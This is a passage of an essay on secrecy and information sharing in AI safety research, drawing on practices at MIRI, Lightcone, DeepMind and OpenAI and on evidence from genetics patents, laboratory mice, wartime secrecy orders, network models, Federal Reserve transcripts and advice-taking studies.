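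Taylor also believed that secrecy had contributed to a psychotic episode she had in October 2017. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and writer, mainly blamed the influence of a group of MIRI critics she belonged to, but she rejected this explanation. One disputed case can't show how much secrecy contributed, but it is probably stressful to believe that your work could be catastrophic and to have almost nobody to discuss it with. Conjecture had the same concern about people whose main project was secret. One reader assumed that military and intelligence organisations have therapists staff can talk to about classified work. Another, who had done classified work for an American company, thought that employees could lose their security clearance if they admitted to a mental health problem.

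### How Lightcone keeps information moving

*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* argues that the best researchers would ideally work in a single organisation that is "open on the inside, closed to the outside", but that MIRI has not lived up to its potential in this respect.

Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, has written rules for open sharing within its team. Staff are supposed to avoid direct messages and write to one another in channels that the whole team can read, except about sensitive or private matters. They copy their emails with outsiders to a shared address and post any statistics they collect. When everyone can see the state of a project, somebody may notice a mistake, and a colleague can take over if the person in charge falls ill. People can also see how hard the others are working and what each of them is good at. Lightcone considers it practically impossible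 to share too much, because reading takes little effort. This depends on the team being small enough for one person to skim everything the others write.

Lightcone's staff are meant to push back when an outside organisation asks for confidentiality, unless they can see a good reason for it. Lightcone thinks many organisations ask out of habit, and it doesn't want those habits to restrict what its staff can tell one another.

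Lightcone wants at least two staff members at any important conversation with outsiders. It prefers talking to writing because talking is faster, but a conversation leaves no record for others to read. When only one staff member attends, the information tends to stay with that person, whereas two will probably discuss it afterwards and the rest of the team will hear about it.

It applies the same reasoning to secrets. If an outsider asks a member of staff to keep something confidential, that person should ask to tell at least one colleague. The outsider may refuse, and accepting the secret may still be right, but staff should count it as a disadvantage that only one of them knows. By Conjecture's formula, if each person is 95 per cent reliable, telling a second person lowers the chance that the secret stays safe from 95 per cent to about 90. But the colleague can spot a mistake or help decide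 what to do, which seems well worth the added risk for most secrets.

One reader suggested that small organisations should also record their meetings, but another warned that this was probably legally risky, since an opponent in a lawsuit can demand to see a group's records. Lightcone's rules describe only how it wants to work, and it has published no comparison with a more secretive team.

### When AI companies stop publishing

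Independent safety researchers also lose out from boundaries they did not choose. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said was meant to protect the company's lead. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind also introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. The company said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

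The head of Iris.ai, a European AI start-up, warned that these restrictions would stifle innovation. Safety researchers who want capabilities to advance more slowly might not mind that, but the restrictions apparently affected more than capabilities research. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claim that DeepMind held back work showing weaknesses in Google's models and in OpenAI's. Outsiders who want to make AI safer particularly need to know where current systems fail. A company may have a good reason to delay such a paper, such as needing time to fix the fault, but the reports gave competition as the motive.

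A six-month delay also matters more in AI than in most sciences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere. He was exaggerating, but a finding about a model may well have little practical use once its developer has replaced it.

Publication review can deter researchers from starting some projects at all. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, not the quality of the work. This affected which projects people were willing to take on, he said, because there seemed little point in spending months on work they might never be able to publish. MIRI had feared the opposite problem, that researchers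 would avoid certain ideas if they expected to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also said that it was much easier to get approval for claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides. If so, outsiders get a more favorable picture of AI than the company's own researchers have.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers also feel they can't study the most advanced models without joining a company. They may be partly wrong, since some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

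One forum contributor thought that independent safety research had become mostly ineffective because it lacked access to private knowledge. The contributor suggested that companies or safety organisations share their private research with outsiders who signed nondisclosure and noncompete agreements. Few academics might accept, since they need to publish, and each new member could leak the research. Someone who had proposed a very similar plan contacted individual researchers and found that it didn't seem to solve any problem they were having. Lack of access to companies' unpublished work may therefore hinder independent researchers less than the contributor thought, though this was a small, informal test.

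### OpenAI's internal compartments

Large companies also restrict what their own staff can learn. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes "information tenting", under which employees can see only the projects they are cleared for. While OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. Some employees found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person as saying, "You either had everything or nothing," and adds that OpenAI has since refined the system.

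OpenAI had serious reasons for tightening security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) links the changes to fears of corporate espionage and says they accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek did not comment. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. This was meant to protect its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, because a thief who copied them would have the finished system.

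These threats justify some of the measures better than others. Keeping computers offline makes it harder to steal weights. Tents would not have stopped distillation, because a rival can distill a model using the product OpenAI offers its customers. Tents do protect unreleased methods, which a departing employee could otherwise describe to a competitor, and a company that spends heavily on research may reasonably accept slower work in exchange. A small safety group has less to protect and fewer colleagues to ask for help, so the same trade would usually be worse for it.

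Publication limits may also drive researchers away. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks where AI researchers work, found that DeepMind hired about 12 research and advanced-engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers told Nolan that the tighter publication rules may have weakened DeepMind's appeal. Current and former employees gave other reasons for the departures, including low morale and rivals' generous pay. The figures also don't show that researchers were looking for openness, since OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left in 2025, when the press reported on its tents.

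### Does secrecy do more damage over time?

In a 1989 essay on technology and national security, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that a country which develops technology in secret gains at first but falls behind in the long run. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, on which somebody's prestige, money or political position depends. Correcting a cherished error means a fight, which in open science happens in journals and at meetings, where outside experts can take part. In a secret project nobody can call on outsiders, so the side with more political strength usually wins, however technical the argument sounds.

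Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy encourages corruption. Officials who never have to justify their decisions in public can tolerate waste and delay that suit them, and their organisation carries these habits into its next secret project. He used this to explain why the Manhattan Project succeeded in building the first atomic bomb in secret. Its scientists brought good habits from open research and had little time to lose them during the war. He was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the United States had entered the war with a well-developed system of secrecy.

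A sympathetic reviewer of the essay noted that it contains few concrete examples and even fewer sources, and that private companies develop most of their products in secret without obviously decaying. Companies may avoid decay because competitors take their business when they make bad decisions, and because their secrets don't need to last long. Apple, for example, mostly has to protect a new product for two or three years. A safety nonprofit is less protected, because it depends more on donors than on customers and may want to keep a dangerous idea secret for decades.

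In reply to the review, a critic agreed that secrecy makes organisations reason less well and makes corruption more likely, but saw no good evidence that the damage grows over time. The National Security Agency and American defence contractors had worked in secret for decades, and he did not think they looked dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. He admitted that this was a rough comparison, since larger budgets could have hidden a decline. He also thought secrecy had sometimes succeeded. Early nuclear scientists were careful about what they published, which may have given the Manhattan Project a decisive lead over its rivals.

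If Kantrowitz was right that the benefits of secrecy eventually run out, a safety group should set a date for ending it. His critic thought the harm from secrecy stays fairly steady, in which case the group can keep a secret for as long as the benefits outweigh that harm. Nobody has the evidence to settle this, but a young group has a particular reason to be cautious about secrecy. Kantrowitz credited the Manhattan Project's success to habits its scientists had learned in the open, and researchers who have only worked in secret may not have had the chance to learn them.

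## What happened in other fields when sharing was restricted?

Kantrowitz and his critic argued about secrecy mostly from examples. Economists have tried to measure its effects by studying cases where some knowledge was harder to get than other knowledge of the same kind. Much of the best evidence comes from genetics, where companies controlled some genes and some laboratory mice but not others. The companies' motives were commercial, so these cases show how restrictions affect research but not how often secrecy prevents harm.

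### Genes under contract and genes under patent

At the end of the 1990s, two rival efforts were sequencing the human genome. The public Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, expected its laboratories to post their data online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company that started sequencing in 1999, published an incomplete draft in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. Its draft included 1,682 genes that the public project had not sequenced. Celera controlled the data on each of these genes until the public project sequenced it too, in 2002 or 2003.

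Celera's terms seem mild compared with many information boundaries in AI safety. Anyone could view the data on its website or order a free DVD if they agreed not to redistribute the data or use it commercially. Academics could use it in their research and publish the results. A company that wanted to sell a product based on a gene had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for the data, although everyone knew that all of it would be free by 2003.

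Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001.

| By 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average publications per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

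These gaps exaggerate the effect of Celera's terms. The public project had targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes left for Celera were less promising on average. Williams therefore adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001. This reduced the shortfall in publications from about 40 per cent of the average for all genes to 15 per cent, and the shortfall in diagnostic tests from 38 per cent to 23 per cent.

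She also followed the same genes over time. While only Celera had a gene's sequence, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers on that gene per year than they otherwise would have, a drop equal to roughly 45 per cent of the average. Her cleanest comparison is among Celera's genes only. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and the earlier literature did not predict which would come first. Scientists were soon publishing as many papers a year on the later group as on the earlier one, but their knowledge of what the later genes do stayed about a year behind for most of the decade. The extra year of restriction may have permanently set back research on those genes by a year.

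Williams estimated from her tests together that the loss of later research and products was 20 to 30 per cent. Some scientists may have switched to other genes, so the loss to research as a whole may have been smaller. She also didn't try to judge whether the world would have been better off without Celera. Its arrival may have sped up the whole sequencing effort, since the public project afterwards brought its completion date forward from 2005 to 2003.

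Celera's terms were mild but still deterred people. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether the ban on redistribution meant that she couldn't share the data with her own graduate students. Academics who hoped to commercialise their work someday could not be sure that the exemption for research covered them. A company with an idea for a diagnostic test had to reveal it to Celera to get a licence, and Celera developed its own products and could have copied the idea.

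*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or commercial investment, even though a patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before they were patented, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading. Sampat and Williams instead compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes the outcome of an application partly a matter of luck.

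The results most likely differ because patents and Celera's contract restrict different things. A patent applicant has to disclose the invention, and the US patent office generally publishes applications after 18 months, including ones it later rejects. Any scientist could read the sequences in both of Sampat and Williams's groups without agreeing to any terms. Their comparison therefore measures only the effect of the owner's right to exclude others, which university scientists often ignore and owners seldom enforce against them. Celera's contract applied before scientists saw any data and made them responsible for where the data went next.

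Neither study tested this explanation directly. A pending patent application might also deter people whether or not the patent office grants it, and comparing successful with unsuccessful applications would miss that effect. Still, both results make sense if conditions on getting and passing on information do more damage than a legal right that the owner rarely uses. On this view, a group that publishes its work and reserves some rights over it will lose much less than one that makes every reader sign an agreement first.

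### Opening access to laboratory mice

Geneticists engineer strains of mice to study particular genes and diseases. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two of the technologies for making them, Cre-lox and Onco. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) describes how access changed after DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999. Before the agreements, academics needed costly licences and had to report their progress to DuPont every year, but afterwards they only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

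*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) followed 2,171 strains of mice, each first described in a scientific article. Researchers who use a strain normally cite that article, so its citations roughly measure how much research has used the strain. The agreements covered 130 of the strains. Most of the others came from a technology whose patent the owner did not enforce, and they served as the comparison group.

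Annual citations to the newly accessible mice rose by 30 per cent relative to the comparison group. The increase grew from 22 per cent in the first few years to 43 per cent later, so it was more than a backlog of postponed papers. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited a particular mouse before rose by 38 per cent, while the 13 per cent increase among those who had could have been chance. The research also spread into new subjects. In the papers citing each mouse, Murray and colleagues found 26 per cent more keywords that were new to that mouse, but no increase in familiar ones.

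Comparing the two technologies helps separate the effect of access from the effect of the conditions attached to it. Before the agreements, researchers could hardly get Cre-lox mice. A nonprofit laboratory already supplied Onco mice, but anyone moving towards a practical application needed a further licence. After the agreements, citations to Cre-lox mice more than doubled in basic research journals and did not change in applied journals. Citations to Onco mice rose by 57 per cent in applied journals, with no clear change in basic ones. Access therefore seems to have mattered most to people doing exploratory research, while the claims on later discoveries seem to have mattered most to people developing applications. Only 28 of the strains were Cre-lox, though, so the size of the increase in Cre-lox citations is uncertain.

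*Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), the final version of the same study, found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. People usually defend restrictions on sharing by saying that nobody will create new things if others can use them freely, but academics had other reasons to make the mice, such as reputation and their own research. AI safety researchers mostly have such reasons too.

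### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

Celera and DuPont wanted people to use what they owned on their terms, whereas a government that fears an enemy wants to keep outsiders from using an invention at all. During the Second World War the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, many in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order halted the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention or apply for a patent abroad. The office lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended, so researchers can see which inventions were kept secret and what became of them.

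The economist Daniel Gross studied the effects of the wartime secrecy orders in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). He found that the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they also held back the commercial use of the inventions and the later work that built on them. Companies that had received orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, some 15 years after the orders ended. It is hard to be sure how much of the shift was due to secrecy, because the government chose fields that mattered to the war, and demand in those fields changed a great deal when the war ended. Even so, Gross's results fit Williams's finding that a temporary restriction can have lasting effects.

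The finding about newcomers probably also applies to small safety groups. If a group asks people to sign something before they can read its work, its existing collaborators will sign and keep working. The people it loses will mostly be strangers who might have used the work in unexpected ways, and the group will never know it lost them. Many people in AI safety also share the problem of the scientist who worried about her graduate students, because others often ask them to keep things confidential without saying what the request covers. Clearer terms would have helped her without harming Celera.

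The percentages can't be applied to AI safety research. A gene sequence is finished, reliable data that laboratories worldwide know how to use. Soares thought that almost nobody outside MIRI could have used its half-finished ideas, and if he was right, publishing them would have led to little further work. The genetic studies also provide very little evidence about compartments inside an organisation, because Celera and DuPont restricted outsiders.

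A more awkward problem is that these economists treated all later research as a benefit. That is reasonable for most work on genes and mice, but a safety insight may also help people build more powerful AI systems. If open access brings in newcomers who take an idea in directions the original researchers never expected, some of those directions may be dangerous. Advocates of sharing argue both that boundaries seriously hinder useful work and that few people act on what others disclose. The evidence from mice supports the first claim but fits the second badly, because many people acted once they could get what they needed. Advocates can reply that researchers already wanted laboratory mice as tools, whereas most opinions about AI strategy are not tools people are waiting for. This seems right, but their case then depends on the kind of information involved.

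### Can a group share too much?

If all the researchers in a field hear the same misleading result, they may all give up on a good idea at once. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explored this possibility in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a mathematical model developed by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

In the model, a group of scientists chooses repeatedly between two options, such as an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that could be slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist starts with an opinion about the new treatment and uses whichever treatment they currently think is better. Those who use the new one get results that depend partly on luck. Every scientist then uses their own results and those of their neighbours in the network to update their opinion by the rules of probability, and chooses again.

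Zollman simulated groups of scientists choosing between an old treatment and a new one, and varied who could see whose results. When all the scientists could see one another's results, they settled on an answer sooner but were wrong more often than when they were arranged in a ring and each saw only the results of the two scientists beside them. Nobody in the model tries a treatment they consider inferior just to learn more about it. If everyone comes to prefer the old treatment when the new one is better, evidence about the new one stops arriving and the group can't discover its mistake.

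A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients. The new one cures either 60 or 40 per cent, and although nobody knows it, the true figure is 60. Anna, Ben, Carla and Dan each think there is a 60 per cent chance that the new treatment is better, so each tries it on ten patients. They have bad luck. Anna cures three patients, Ben five, Carla six and Dan five.

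Every cure multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 1.5 (60 ÷ 40), and every failure divides them by 1.5. If all four share their results, they see 19 cures and 21 failures. Their odds fall from 1.5 to 1.5 ÷ 1.5², or about 0.67, so each now gives the new treatment only a 40 per cent chance of being better. All four go back to the old treatment and never find out that they were wrong. The chance of a first round this bad is about 7 per cent.

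Now suppose they sit in a ring, in that order, so that Anna and Carla can't see each other's results. Carla sees 16 cures in 30 patients, becomes more confident and carries on, while the other three stop. If the new treatment then cures six in ten patients, as it should on average, their confidence in it changes as follows.

| | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
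| Anna | 60% | 23% | 23% | 60% |
| Ben | 60% | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Carla | 60% | 77% | 88% | 99% |
| Dan | 60% | 40% | 60% | 88% |

Carla's second round persuades Ben and Dan to try again, and their results then bring Anna back. The group reaches the right answer only because Carla did not hear about Anna's bad luck. She knew less after the first round as a result, but she continued to gather evidence.

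In a later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman suggested that something similar happened in medicine. Some doctors in the early 20th century suspected that bacteria caused stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study of stomach biopsies failed to find the bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. If fewer people had known about the 1954 study, someone might have kept looking. One historical case can't show how often this happens, and wide publication must also have saved many researchers from pursuing wrong ideas.

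*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, showed that limited communication helps noticeably in this model only when the problem is hard to learn about, meaning that there are few scientists, each round produces little data, and the two options are close in quality. Otherwise a fully connected group is faster and nearly always right. In the example above, if each of the four researchers had treated 100 patients instead of ten, the first round would have had less than a one in 10,000 chance of putting them all off.

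An experiment with real people also favoured faster communication. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 people searched for oil on a hidden map. Each player could see where three others had drilled and how much they had found. The maps had a large peak that was hard to find and many smaller ones where players could get stuck. Groups did better in networks that spread information quickly, although earlier theory suggested that slow networks would do better on such maps. Because every player had three neighbours, the experiment varied how quickly information travelled across the group, not how much each person could see. The players also faced a different problem from Zollman's scientists, since drilling in a spot told them reliably how good it was. The experiment is evidence against a general rule that slow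 communication helps, but it doesn't refute Zollman's model.

Small safety groups work in conditions uncomfortably close to those in which the Zollman effect appears. They have few researchers, their results are often ambiguous, and it is hard to tell which of two research programmes is more promising. It is quite possible that the whole field would hear one discouraging result and abandon a good approach too early.

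But secrecy is a clumsy way to prevent this. In the model, the group goes wrong when everyone stops testing the better option. A group can avoid that by asking one person to keep testing it while everyone continues to share results. Zollman found that strong initial opinions could preserve variety about as well as poor communication. Combining the two worked badly, because stubborn scientists who heard little from one another took too long to agree.

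The model also gives little support to the kinds of secrecy that MIRI and Conjecture practised. Carla benefited from not hearing other people's results, but a group that publishes nothing and still reads everyone else's papers can follow the rest of the field into a mistake. The scientists in the model test their favoured option every round, while people with a secret idea about AI often never test it.

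### Speaking on the record

Openness can also change what people are willing to say. MIRI thought its researchers brainstormed more freely in closed rooms, but it had no comparison group. A better comparison comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff recorded its meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993 they learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts going back to 1976. The Fed soon agreed to publish them, with a delay of five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected no outside audience with what they said once they knew there would be one.

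In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied how members' remarks changed after 1993. They used software that sorts the words in a text into topics to measure how many subjects each member raised and how closely one member's remarks followed another's. The economy was changing over the same years, so simply comparing meetings before and after 1993 could have been misleading. They therefore looked at whether newer members changed more than experienced ones. They reasoned that someone whose reputation is still unsettled has more to gain or lose from having their remarks read.

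Publication seems to have made the committee's newer members both more diligent and more conformist. After 1993, they covered more topics and referred to data more often when the committee discussed the state of the economy, which suggests that they prepared more thoroughly. In discussions of what to do about interest rates, they took less part in the back-and-forth and kept closer to the subjects that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, was talking about.

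To judge which change mattered more, Hansen, McMahon and Prat measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues talked about later. Newer members became more influential after 1993, so they concluded that the gain from better preparation was probably larger. The measure is indirect, since colleagues may take up a topic because it is useful or because it is safe, and influence on the conversation doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates.

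The study gives MIRI's claim some support. Newer members became more cautious in the debate over interest rates, even though nobody outside would read their words for five years, and brainstorming is more like that debate than like the prepared remarks about the economy. In a safety group, the people most affected would probably be junior researchers who hope to be hired or funded by the people who might read the transcript. That is a good reason not to publish a record of every exploratory conversation.

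The Federal Reserve results give little reason to keep the research that comes out of discussions secret, since the prospect of readers seems to have improved the work members prepared. The effect on conversation would probably also be weaker in most safety groups, because journalists and financial markets closely study what the Federal Reserve says, while very few people would read a small nonprofit's notes. The results also don't count against sharing freely within a team, because committee members had always spoken in front of all their colleagues, and the 1993 change only meant that outsiders would eventually be able to read what they said.

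## How often do people act on what others tell them?

Advocates of sharing say that hardly anyone responds to opinions about AI strategy, whereas many geneticists were waiting for DuPont's mice. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a response. A listener may change her mind, mention the idea in her own work, or do something she would not otherwise have done. Researchers have studied all three and found quite different results.

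### How an idea comes to look too dangerous to share

One advocate of sharing described on LessWrong how people talk themselves into secrecy. Suppose a man thinks of a new use for brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain directly to a computer. The idea looks powerful, and the only reason he hadn't pursued it earlier is that he hadn't thought of it. He assumes that other people aren't working on it because they haven't thought of it either. If so, telling them would change what they do, so he decides to keep quiet.

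The advocate thought that some of these inferences are usually correct, but that the last one rarely is. Other people have often had the idea already and ignored it because they don't take hypotheticals seriously. Hearing it from someone else is unlikely to change their minds.

For the man's silence to prevent harm, roughly five things must be true:

1. The idea works about as well as he thinks.
2. The people who could use it haven't already thought of it.
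3. At least one of them would hear about it from him.
4. That person would take it seriously.
5. That person would act on it and do harm that would not have happened anyway.

If these five steps are independent and each has a 60 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. The 60 per cent is only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these probabilities. But overconfidence at each step compounds. Someone who puts each step at 90 per cent will give the whole chain a 59 per cent chance, which is more than seven times too high if 60 per cent is right. Conjecture multiplied probabilities in the same way to show that a large group will probably leak a secret, while here the calculation suggests that many leaks won't matter.

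The calculation can also mislead. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. The steps aren't really independent, because an idea that works is easier to take seriously and more tempting to use. Even 8 per cent is a high probability if the harm would be a catastrophe.

The questioner replied that a good researcher gets the whole chain right at least some of the time. In the questioner's view, powerful people often don't know all their options and may copy a choice that somebody shows them. The questioner had already talked with several billionaires, and guessed that a year of effort would give a good chance of five minutes with Bill Gates. The advocate thought the difficulty in such a meeting would be getting the relevant information across at all.

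The questioner was more worried about spreading the wrong information. Someone might publish an article listing 50 attractive uses for brain-computer interfaces and realise three years later that some of them would hurt people while making money for investors. By then a start-up founder may have read the article, and the author can't take it back.

The advocate agreed that this was a reasonable worry but said it was a different one, because the author in the example thought the ideas were good. A policy of keeping quiet about ideas that seem dangerous would not have stopped the article. Only a policy of publishing almost nothing would have stopped it, and that would also have stopped harmless 50-item lists. The questioner suggested discussing actual examples, but neither gave a case in which an obscure person's idea had done serious damage.

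### Changing an estimate

Psychologists have a standard way to measure how far people move towards someone else's opinion. A participant estimates a number, sees another person's estimate, and may then revise her own. The "weight of advice" is the fraction of the distance she moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that a person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely. Suppose a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and an adviser says 1830. If the student changes her answer to 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the advice, which is a weight of about 0.27. She should have moved further, because the canal opened in 1869 and the midpoint of the two guesses is less than two years off. When two people are about equally well informed, averaging their estimates usually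 works better than relying on either.

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people give their own opinions more weight than an adviser's, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), Yaniv asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events and paid them for accuracy. The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, although the advisers were about as accurate as they were.

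In a second experiment, with 48 students, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from each student's own answer. He also divided the students into two groups by how accurate their first answers were.

| Average weight of advice | Advice close to own answer | Further away | Furthest away |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable students | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less knowledgeable students | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

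The students who knew most gave very little weight to advice that differed greatly from what they already thought. If researchers behave the same way, a radical idea about AI will have the least influence on the experts who could do the most with it. That would make sharing radical ideas somewhat less risky, but it would also make these experts less likely to act on the ones that are right.

Later studies found people somewhat more willing to listen. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 sets of data from more than 17,000 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. It rose to 0.48 when participants had reason to think the advice was good. The true average may be lower, because there were signs that weaker results went unpublished. The average also combines different reactions. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues,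 in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 responses and found that people most often compromise and seldom adopt advice completely. In some of the studies, though, people rejected advice more often than they compromised.

Yaniv thought people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. His students saw only a number, so a paper that explains its reasoning might persuade readers more. But in one experiment in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants still trusted themselves too much even though they knew how accurate they and their advisers were.

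People seem to listen more when they have asked for help. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) studied a Norwegian game show whose contestants estimated things such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours. They could win up to about $10,000, and three times in a show they could ask for advice from relatives, celebrities or viewers in their home town. The average weight of that advice was 0.58, so contestants trusted it more than their own estimates. There were only 49 contestants, and their situation differed from the students' in several ways, including the difficulty of the questions and the national audience. Still, the result matters for dangerous ideas, because an engineer searching for a cheaper way to train AI systems is more like the contestant who asks for help than the student who gets a stranger's guess about the Suez Canal.

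These experiments contradict the claim that nobody cares what others think, if that means people ignore opinions put in front of them. But every participant saw the advice, had to answer again, and could change the answer with no effort. Someone who posts an idea online first has to get people to read it. Even convinced readers may do nothing, because acting on an idea can take months of work.

### Citing a paper

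Citations show whether other researchers noticed a paper enough to mention it, and a few papers get most of them. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (2026) found that about 70 per cent of a leading scientist's citations go to the top tenth of their papers, and only a few per cent to the bottom half. Citations are spread just as unevenly among scientists. The most cited tenth of a university's scientists receive about 65 per cent of its citations and the least cited half about 3 per cent, so on average a scientist in the first group gets more than 100 times as many citations as one in the second.

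It is unclear whether attention is even more concentrated among preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, than among journal articles. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) found that citations are more unequal among preprints, but *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) judged them to be less concentrated. The 2026 paper puts the share of citations going to the top 1 per cent of journal articles in 2010 at about 17 per cent.

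A published paper usually gets some response, but the response is typically small. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that only 1.5 per cent of the papers in its sample had no citations after five years, although some early studies had claimed that most scientific papers are never cited. It also mentions an earlier count in which 4 per cent of papers were uncited in biomedical science, 8 per cent in chemistry and 11 per cent in physics. *Uncited papers are not unread* (2020) points out that such figures depend heavily on how long after publication the citations are counted.

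A citation doesn't show that anyone used a paper's result, since it may be a criticism or a courtesy. Citations also miss the readers safety researchers worry about most: a company may build a published method into its product without ever citing the paper, and AI systems trained on public text leave no citations either. Citations are therefore better evidence of whether a paper helped other academics than of whether it helped someone do harm.

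### Acting on information

Action is harder to study, but some field research comes close to measuring it. Yaniv describes a 1989 review of genetic counselling, in which specialists advise people about the risk of passing on an inherited disease. Counselling did not greatly change whether people had children, even though the advice was expert and concerned their own families. The best predictor of their decision was what they had intended beforehand.

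Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 49 field experiments on political campaigns' visits, calls, letters and advertising. Its best estimate of their average effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election was zero. Voters in those elections are unusually hard to persuade because they usually know which party they prefer and hear from both sides. Many of the experiments also measured the choice by survey, which only approximates how people vote.

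Officials can be more responsive when information helps them do something they already want to do. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues told a randomly chosen group of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters than those of mayors who hadn't heard about the research. Most of the mayors didn't change their municipality's practice, but the effect is large for a short explanation of somebody else's research. It also contradicts the idea that anyone who could benefit from a finding must already know about it.

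The letters were cheap, simple and well tested, and they brought in money. Few opinions about AI strategy share these traits, but a tested method for cutting the price of training an AI system would, and AI companies would have at least as much reason to adopt it as the mayors had to send letters. The evidence therefore supports the case for sharing untested ideas and strategic opinions more than the case for sharing finished techniques.

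### What happens when people with a large audience speak?

Advocates of sharing exclude people who already get a lot of attention, and three well-known cases suggest they are right to do so. The cases also show how hard it is to tell whether a text caused anything.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that machines much smarter than people might be impossible to control. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early in 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised it on his blog as the best thing he had seen on the subject. That December the two men and several others announced OpenAI, a company they had founded to build AI.

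It's much less clear that they would have acted differently without the book. Musk had already told CNBC in June 2014, shortly before it came out, that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on a technology that might be dangerous. When Altman proposed an AI project to Musk in a May 2015 email, later made public in a lawsuit, the reason he gave was that somebody other than Google should get there first. The book may have sharpened worries they already had, or given them respectable support for a plan they liked for other reasons.

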